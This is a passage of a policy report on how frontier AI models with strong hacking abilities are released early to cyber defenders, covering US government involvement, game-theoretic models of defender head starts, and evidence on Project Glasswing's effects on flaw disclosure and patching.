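On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the government was taking over the choice of partners altogether. Quartz (2026) and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) both relay CNBC's report that companies would need approval for their partner lists under a new programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse. The June order had called for one, but only to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If Gold Eagle is that body, its role had grown considerably.

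A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources were anonymous, so its report alone doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's rules, which are better evidence, provide for joint review with the government at the highest tier, Specialized Access, but don't mention it for the lower tiers. The published evidence therefore shows that officials share the choice for the most sensitive uses, but not that they approve every partner.

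The framework the order required could have cleared this up. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details of its contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) established that the framework left out open models, a large gap because nobody can recall such models. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition from left and right was calling for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that had read it were the big ones and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

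The list of trusted partners was no clearer. The Information reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies whose own agencies test these models.

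Two later steps have produced more public commitments, but none on who receives a model early. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines under the accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could look at how a company picks its early-access partners, but the announced deadlines don't require that.

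### Is it voluntary?

The administration maintains that developers don't need its permission to release a model. The order rules out a licence requirement, and a White House official disputed that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6 in July, saying it had not needed one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) included that denial but also reported that the administration was lifting its restrictions on the model. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the government's request but thought it unwise to do so.

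Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* criticizes the administration from the left. It argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing whatever the order calls it. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one.

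The export controls contradict the spirit of the order more than its wording, although the think tank calls them a stark contradiction. The clause on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves departments' powers under existing law. The licensing clause therefore gives developers little protection, because the government could promise not to license models under the order and still require a licence under export law, as it did ten days later.

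The threat theory doesn't fully explain OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic suspended its models, so some cooperation would probably have happened anyway. But it had not planned to restrict the launch to government-approved customers. The government also has means of persuasion other than threats. Fenwick notes that it is an important customer for many of these companies, and Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still in talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake. A company in that position has strong reasons to agree to a voluntary request.

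Critics on the right have objected more on grounds of speed than of law. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that it would be dangerous for the country to abandon the pro-innovation strategy Trump had set out a year earlier. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports similar alarm among investors, who feared that the government would slow American companies while Chinese ones released models freely. However, the Center for American Progress notes that experts across the political spectrum describe the system as licensing, and in June Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) wrote that the export controls had in effect created a licensing regime.

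The evidence from June suggests that the order is voluntary but the system as a whole is not entirely so. Anthropic had no choice about the directive, and although OpenAI did have one about GPT-5.6, it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Companies may have more freedom under the August framework, but outsiders can't check that without seeing its text.

### Companies or elected officials?

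There is a good case for involving the government. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system affects people who never bought it, and those people can vote out a president but have no say at Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials also have intelligence about foreign attackers that companies lack, and they have no product to sell, though a government equity stake in OpenAI would weaken that advantage. The administration's own argument is narrower. It wants to ensure that models this powerful have adequate safeguards before criminals and foreign spies can reach them.

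Even some critics agree that the government should be able to restrict models, but they object to officials using that power without safeguards. In its protest against the June directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress would also let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

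OpenAI accepted the June arrangement, a restricted launch, as the fastest way to a wide release. It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide release, but its argument still holds, because defenders outside the 20 companies had to wait for Sol however good their reasons for wanting it. The same argument counts against OpenAI's own Red tier, where the company also decides which defenders have to wait.

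The Center for American Progress raises a more serious danger, favouritism. It imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It presents these as hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened, but the public might not find out if the access list were secret. Favouritism by the government would also reach further than favouritism by a company, because the government can influence access to every American frontier model at once, while a company controls access only to its own.

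### More public, more predictable or easier to challenge?

The government's involvement has made the choice less public. In April Anthropic named eleven partners and explained in general terms why it had picked them. By October it had published detailed conditions for applicants. The government has published neither the names of the organisations it cleared for Mythos 5 nor the conditions they had to meet. The June letter, the cyber threshold and the framework are not public either. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers and a list of organisations with Mythos 5 could show thieves where to find it. But neither reason justifies keeping the rules for becoming a trusted partner secret.

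It also didn't make access more predictable in the summer. Anthropic had to withdraw two models overnight over a jailbreak it considered trivial. Four days after the directive, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos, without visible objection, but four days later it had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was also hard to tell who was in charge. The order assigns the central technical decision to the NSA director, but the Commerce Secretary signed the letters to Anthropic and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Altman said the Treasury Secretary also took part in the talks over GPT-5.6. Investors told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. The framework may have given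 large developers such rules in August, but a hospital or a small security firm still can't read them.

On the third test the government does better in principle, since people can take an agency to court or press their representatives to question it. Several senators have written to the administration about the framework. A lawsuit can also force the government to disclose the basis for a decision. In February and March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind its decision. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim".

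Nothing comparable has happened over early access. Legion's suit ended before a ruling, and the June order gives a rejected organisation no enforceable right to a place on the list, to an explanation or to an appeal. The applicant may not know whether the company or the government turned it down, and each can refer its questions to the other.

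## Why would giving defenders a model first make people safer?

Early access protects the public only if the early users fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The argument for differential access is that defenders need extra time because their job has more steps. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker can still finish first.

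### Why attackers can be faster

Attackers can skip most of the testing that defenders do before installing a patch. Software makers test patches before shipping them, and administrators test them again before installing them, because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many airports. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) concluded that frontier AI would probably benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, and recommended early and differential access for defenders.

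Some evidence suggests that attackers don't have an advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems under the same conditions, and the two roles did almost equally well. But these contests left out the delays of real patching. If attackers do have an advantage, it may come mostly from the time repairs take to reach users, which a better model does little to shorten.

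In the long run, AI may well favour defenders. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to help programmers write new software with far fewer flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar prediction about code that AI reviews before release, but adds that people wrote most of the code already in use. The most dangerous period would then be the transition, while old software is still full of flaws that a new model can find. The argument is therefore for a temporary head start rather than permanent secrecy.

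### The release as a game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by setting when each side gets its new model. The defender and attacker then race over one or more software flaws in week-long rounds. The researchers work backwards from the last round to find the best play for both sides for each date the lab could choose, then pick the date that is best for the lab.

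The speed of the race depends on five capability rates. Each is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds in one round. The tasks are finding a flaw, writing an exploit, turning a published patch into an exploit, writing a patch, and testing a patch. A player who fails tries again in the next round. A new model raises the rates, but shipping a tested patch always takes one round.

The attacker does damage each round it uses a finished exploit. The damage is *d* × (1 − *s*), where *d* is the harm if nobody has installed the patch and *s* is the share of systems that have. That share is zero until the patch ships, then rises by about 11 percentage points a round, so the patch takes nine rounds to reach everyone. No AI model in the game speeds this up. Landolt and colleagues based the pace on industry data showing that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw.

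The release window, *W*, is the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new model. If *W* is zero, the lab releases the model to everyone at once. The lab can also withhold it from both sides for the whole game. The lab's payoff is *u*(*W*) − *cW*, where *u* is the defender's welfare (the damage suffered and the cost of running the model, both counted as losses) and *c* is what the lab loses for each extra round it holds the model back.

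### A worked example

Suppose each uncertain step has a 0.2 chance of succeeding per round with the old model and a 0.5 chance with the new one. A step with chance *p* takes 1/*p* rounds on average, so it takes five rounds with the old model and two with the new. The defender has three such steps (finding the flaw, writing the patch and testing it) and then needs one round to ship the patch. The attacker has two (finding the flaw and writing the exploit).

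| Who has the new model | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after | Chance that the exploit comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 16 rounds | 10 rounds | 73% |
| Both sides | 7 rounds | 4 rounds | 81% |
| Defender only | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 33% |
| Defender at once, attacker after 5 rounds | 7 rounds | 7 rounds | 44% |

The last row treats progress as steady. In five rounds with the old model, the attacker completes 5 × 0.2 = 1 step on average. The other step takes two rounds with the new model, which makes seven in total. (Allowing for luck, the exact average is 6.8.)

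Giving both sides the new model cuts the attacker's average lead from six rounds to three. But the attacker wins the race slightly more often, and users still take as long as before to install the patch. The defender gets ahead only when it has the better model and the attacker does not. Even with that head start, the exploit comes first about one time in three.

### What the calibrated game shows

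Nobody has measured the real capability rates, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them in the roles of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert received published results from tests of hacking and software repair, then estimated the five rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. On average, the panel put the chance of writing a working exploit in one round at 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Mythos Preview, more than a sixfold rise. The rates for writing and testing patches roughly tripled.

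These estimates imply that defenders were once slightly ahead. Adding up the average waits for a single flaw, as in the example, gives about 39 rounds for an attacker with GPT-4o and about 35 for a defender with the same model. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 and the defender 10. The defender's longer list of steps became a disadvantage only as models got better at writing exploits.

The full game has the same pattern. When both sides have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale but hardly changes the defender's welfare, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare improves to −9.47 and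 attack frequency falls to 0.26.

The researchers tested how much this result depends on the panel's estimates by varying them at random. For each of the four upgrades from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of rates around the panel's averages, with a spread that matched the disagreement between the simulated experts. Early release to the defender was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

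This doesn't mean that early release has an 80 to 95% chance of being the right policy, because the draws varied only the capability rates and the game is set up so that a head start can't hurt the defender. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, and the only argument against a longer window is the penalty for delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that penalty. They set it at 0.05 per round, a twentieth of the damage from a round of attacks on fully unpatched systems, because a temporary window beat the alternatives around that value in a test case. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, early release stayed best at every penalty they tried, but the best length changed. The 24-round window, about 168 days, that was best for a race over two flaws is therefore not a recommendation. With one flaw, the typical best window was only 12 rounds.

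A different model supports the idea that relative speed matters most. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is especially sensitive to how fast attackers work compared with defenders. It also notes that defenders can slow attackers without AI, for instance by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Promote, manage or deny access

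The game has only one defender, who either has the new model or doesn't. A real developer has to choose among thousands of organisations and can give each a different level of access. Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report, proposed three strategies for deciding who gets what access. They are meant for different levels of danger, and a developer can combine them.

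Promoting access suits models with modest hacking skills, or with skills that people can already get from open models. The developer makes the model widely available and helps defenders start using it, for example with funding or through the security companies they already pay. Managing access suits more dangerous models. The developer sets tiers of access and can adjust them as the risks change.

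Denying access by default is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the hacking abilities of a state, or one that finds flaws so quickly that private disclosure no longer works. Even then, the 2025 report recommends giving a few carefully chosen defenders access, because a total ban would leave defenders exposed to any state or criminal group that obtained a similar model. To spread the benefit, the operator could use the model to test other organisations' systems and share only the results with them.

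The report also suggests choosing defenders by how much other people depend on them and how well they could use and protect the model. Large makers of operating systems do well on both and come first. Utilities and other essential services with little security expertise are also a priority, but need much more help. Independent researchers come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they can find flaws that affect everyone.

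Ee and Kraprayoon see Project Glasswing as close to one of their own proposals for managed access, but they argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. They want the US government to lead an effort like Operation Warp Speed, its programme for developing and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would decide which defenders are most exposed, pay for tools that a hospital or water company can use, and send engineers to install them.

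### Do attackers stay a generation behind?

In Landolt's game, the attacker cannot get the new model until the window closes. In practice, attackers might steal it, misuse a partner's account or use a rival model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that restricting a model to a few users makes it a valuable target, so its security depends on every partner and contractor as well as the developer.

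Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for this. A head start works in this model only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it forever barely helps, because the attackers have usually won already. If defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year, which is Commey's starting assumption, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time.

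If attackers also get early access, the main conclusion of Landolt and colleagues fails, because defenders no longer have a head start. Restricting access can then do harm, because defenders outside the programme would face attackers with better models than their own, though partners may be no worse off. Commey shows that this is likely whenever skilled attackers find substitutes for the restricted model faster than ordinary defenders do.

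Commey also compared a wider range of policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Giving defenders the model first was best in 31.3% of them, while publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities either. But early access looks much less certain to be the best policy once the comparison includes benefits from open release and other ways in for attackers.

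### Do the right defenders get the model, and do people install the fixes?

Giving a large software supplier early access can protect people outside the programme, because one patch can reach millions of machines. It doesn't help with software that no partner maintains. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that programs written for the US government fall outside Glasswing, and that only the government can secure them. If the developer chooses the wrong defenders, early access may make the partners safer without protecting the public.

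Some defenders may not need the strongest model. Experts told Axios that companies can defend themselves against AI-driven attacks without one (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026). Smaller companies often can't afford the best models even when they can get access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. A cheaper tool and someone to install it may help a hospital with old software and one overworked administrator more than a place in Glasswing would.

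Even with the right partners, many patches may go uninstalled. Hospitals and utilities run their systems around the clock, so installing every patch would disrupt them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that these operators need help deciding which flaws matter most, and other protections for when they can't patch. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes trusted access as useful when it comes with quick decisions about what to fix first and an effective way to make repairs.

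Finding more flaws can even backfire if users are slow to install patches, because attackers can turn each published patch into an exploit. In Landolt's game, up to 54% of attackers' exploits came from patches when there were two flaws and users were slow to install them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which mathematically models flaws waiting for repair, finds that defenders keep the expected number of exploits finite only if both discovery and patching outpace the growth in attackers' activity.

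An early patch may not reduce damage if users don't install it, and a programme could report thousands of discoveries while leaving most people as exposed as before. The measure to watch is the number of protected systems, because counts of flaws or partners can't replace it. Producing fixes may be going better than installing them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms in Glasswing fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite disclosing many more. In Landolt's game, the rates for writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare more than the rate for finding flaws, so developers may do more good by improving their models at repair than at discovery.

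### Can a language model estimate the rates?

Landolt's estimates use a method that Lorenz and Fritz, who also worked on the game, introduced in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). It imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz tested it by hiding an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. With the two frontier models they tried, the predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, far better than guessing the mean.

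The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In another test, changing the expert role while keeping the same model shifted first estimates by 2.4 points on average, compared with 4.8 points when the model changed and the role stayed the same. Landolt and colleagues used five roles but only one model, so their random draws probably vary too little and the 80 to 95% figure probably overstates the certainty of the result.

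Comparisons between simulated and human experts have had mixed results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average. However, the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their answers did not always imply more risk from a model that could solve harder tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises the deeper problem that such estimates are circular, because they come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. Landolt and colleagues did not let any model rate itself, but OpenAI built both GPT-5.1 and two of the five models that GPT-5.1 rated.

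The panel estimated a 0.37 chance that Mythos Preview will help a defender finish testing a patch in a given week. Unlike a benchmark score, this estimate can't be checked against a known answer. If such estimates are wrong, the recommended window and the predicted fall in attacks are wrong too. If the panel had given Mythos Preview the same exploit-writing rate as Opus 4.6, 0.14 instead of 0.26, the attacker would lose its lead and need about ten rounds on average, the same as the defender. A head start would still help then, but releasing the model to everyone at once would be much less dangerous.

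## What did Project Glasswing do for software security?

The firms in Project Glasswing disclosed far more flaws in their own products after they got access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have not kept up with the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Nobody has yet shown that either effort reduced the damage attackers did.

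The evidence on the firms comes mainly from a November 2026 study by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, which used public records instead of simulated estimates. A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and a dated entry that names the affected product and often the finder. Separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used.

### Which firms did the study compare?

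Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. They include every CVE from that period and 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database. The study follows 13 firms with access, which it calls treated firms: the eleven outside partners Anthropic named in April, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May.

Mosk compared the change in disclosures at firms with access to the model with the change at firms without it over the same months. Counting disclosures before and after April only at the firms with access would be misleading, because AI tools were improving everywhere. If disclosures tripled at firms with access and rose by half at the others, for example, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. The main comparison covers the six months before and the six months after the launch.

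The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. None of them could join Glasswing because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. Other companies are harder to use for comparison because Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations it admitted in June. Many of the Chinese firms also make products similar to those of the treated firms. Before the launch, memory-handling mistakes, the kind AI finds most easily, made up 41% of the Chinese firms' disclosed flaws and 33% of the treated firms'.

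The Chinese state regulates disclosure, which weakens this group as a comparison. Since 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had quietly tightened these rules after April, the treated firms would have looked better by comparison.

Mosk looked for signs of such a change and found none. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46. Independent bodies, which can publish a flaw without the vendor's cooperation, went from 99 a month to 123, so their share barely changed. The number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 a month to 57. The typical delay before publication grew from 1.6 days to 8.1, but it had been 7.9 days in 2024. These checks would miss any flaw that officials kept out of every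 public database.

Mosk also compared the treated firms with 26 large firms outside China, among them Oracle, Intel, Adobe and several banks. These firms could buy the same public AI models as Glasswing's members, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of Mythos Preview. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. At least one of them, Cloudflare, seems to have had access already, since Anthropic's May update used it as an example of a partner's results.

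### More disclosures, including serious ones

Disclosures at the treated firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month, from a starting average of 29. The increase began in March, when partners were already using the model but Anthropic had not yet announced it. Mosk found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier. With the real date, the effect stayed large when Mosk left out any one of the 13 firms.

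The average hides big differences between firms, as these monthly figures from the study show:

| Firm | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (treated) | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google (treated) | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple (treated) | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation (treated) | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| CrowdStrike (treated) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
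| Huawei (Chinese) | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Oracle (other) | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |

The average treated firm went from 29 flaws a month to about 116, and Microsoft and Google account for much of that raw increase. The estimate of 36 is lower mainly because Mosk's method gives each firm's percentage change equal weight. Oracle was not a named partner, yet its disclosures rose even faster. It may have joined in June or used other models, but the public record doesn't show which.

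The extra flaws included high-impact ones, those with an above-median potential for damage, which rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, or about 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled. Someone can spot these only by understanding what the program is supposed to do.

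The clearest sign that the model was responsible comes from the flaws that firms' own security teams found. These teams published about 4 such flaws a month per firm before the launch and 32 after it. The typical time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw also fell, from 75 days to 22. If firms had just been clearing out old reports, that time would have risen.

### How much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview?

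Project Glasswing probably doesn't account for all of the 120% increase. The treated firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 large firms outside China, and the statistical evidence is weaker. One reason is that this comparison covers only the first two months, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller. Another is that any hidden Glasswing members among the 26 would shrink the difference.

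But the main estimate partly measures the advantage of having any leading American model, because Mythos Preview was not the only one the Chinese firms lacked. They were also barred from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. They could not use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either, which came out in April and did about as well as Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

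Mosk tried to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Opus 4.6 by allowing for a change at the treated firms from February onwards. This lowered the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to about 63%. The adjustment probably removes too much, because it attributes the change in March to Opus 4.6 although partners already had Mythos Preview that month. Early access seems to have raised disclosures substantially, but the 120% estimate is best read as the gap between firms with the best American models and firms without them.

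Disclosures of serious software flaws kept rising across the industry after Project Glasswing expanded. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The July total was about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Did the firms fix flaws more slowly?

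A firm that finds twice as many flaws could take longer to fix each one. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once the vendor has shipped a fix. Glasswing's vendors were no slower to fix flaws reported this way than before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

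Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu package other people's software and pass fixes on to users. Their security teams had no access to Mythos Preview, but they typically shipped a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw within a day of its publication.

Both measures leave out flaws that a firm has found but not yet fixed, so neither would show a growing backlog. They also don't cover whether users install the fixes, and Mosk has no data on that.

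### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the treated firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The chance that a flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers were already using it when the firm published it, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms elsewhere.

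The number of exploited flaws did not change, despite what look like impressive gains in safety. Both before and after the launch, the treated firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The exploited share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Suppose attackers exploit 7 of 500 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If firms then disclose 1,100 flaws and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to 0.6%, even though no attacks were prevented.

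Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Attacks on Chinese products usually become known much later, a median of 175 days after publication, so the main comparison rests on very few cases. Within three months of publication, attackers had exploited eight flaws in Chinese firms' products and 59 in the treated firms' products. Compared with the large firms elsewhere, the fall within one month was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the fall within three months was clearer.

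Early access may still have prevented some attacks, even though the count did not change. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The treated firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

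Reassuringly, attackers don't seem to have used the additional flaws that were disclosed, even though researchers published more exploit code, roughly in line with the increase in disclosures.

Similarly, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

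### Independent researchers moved to other code

Large software firms also depend on outside researchers, whom they pay through "bug bounty" programmes for each valid flaw reported. From April, these researchers were competing without Mythos Preview against security teams that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and measured how much of their work that year was on the treated firms' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on that code reported an estimated 57% fewer flaws in it than they otherwise would have, based on a comparison with researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had moved to other code rather than stopped looking.

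The loss was small for most of these researchers. Among the 981 who had done more than half their work on the treated firms' code, it amounted to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to Glasswing, since these researchers' output at the treated firms was already declining gradually in 2025.

The treated firms still had enough outside help. Reports from outsiders to the average firm roughly tripled, from 18 a month to 54, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Some of these newcomers probably used public AI models. If the established researchers moved because of Glasswing, firms outside the programme gained some of their attention, a benefit not included in a count of Glasswing's own fixes.

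### Ten thousand serious flaws and 271 Firefox fixes

Anthropic's count is much larger than Mosk's. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the programme's first month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 treated firms.

Most of the gap arises because Anthropic counted the flaws partners had found, while Mosk counted those firms had published. Vendors normally keep a flaw private until they have a fix, and some flaws may never get a public entry. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs internet services, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data include no disclosures from the company in April or May. A firm that fixes a flaw on its own servers often has nothing for customers to install and little reason to publish.

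The figure of 10,000 also depends on who judged the severity. Anthropic did not explain how partners rated the flaws they found, but it did publish a check of its separate search through open-source software. Reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%. If the partners' ratings held up at a similar rate, the number of serious flaws would be closer to 6,000, which is still a lot for one month.

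Firefox is the best-documented case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model identified 271 bugs fixed in version 150 of the browser. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Before using Mythos Preview, Mozilla had built a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 searched for bugs and had to produce a test that reproduced each one, which filtered out speculative reports. Mozilla credits both the better model and this system for the results. It doesn't usually check whether a bug leads to a working attack, and a criminal would normally have to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Still, users received these repairs, which makes them stronger evidence than a count of findings.

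Mozilla's records also show why CVE counts from different firms aren't comparable. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVE identifiers, so three identifiers cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports the flaws to their maintainers. This is the part of its work that outsiders can follow most closely, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May:

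| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are fixing a larger share of the flaws reported to them, but the backlog has tripled. In May, Anthropic could reasonably point out that most reports were recent and that its policy gives maintainers 90 days. That explains less of the backlog now, because even if every patch so far had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier, only about 40% of the flaws reported by then would be patched. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some fixes.

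VulnCheck's review counted only 217 flaws marked fixed, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's count of fixes is higher, at 629, because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of patches, but neither figure shows how many users have installed them.

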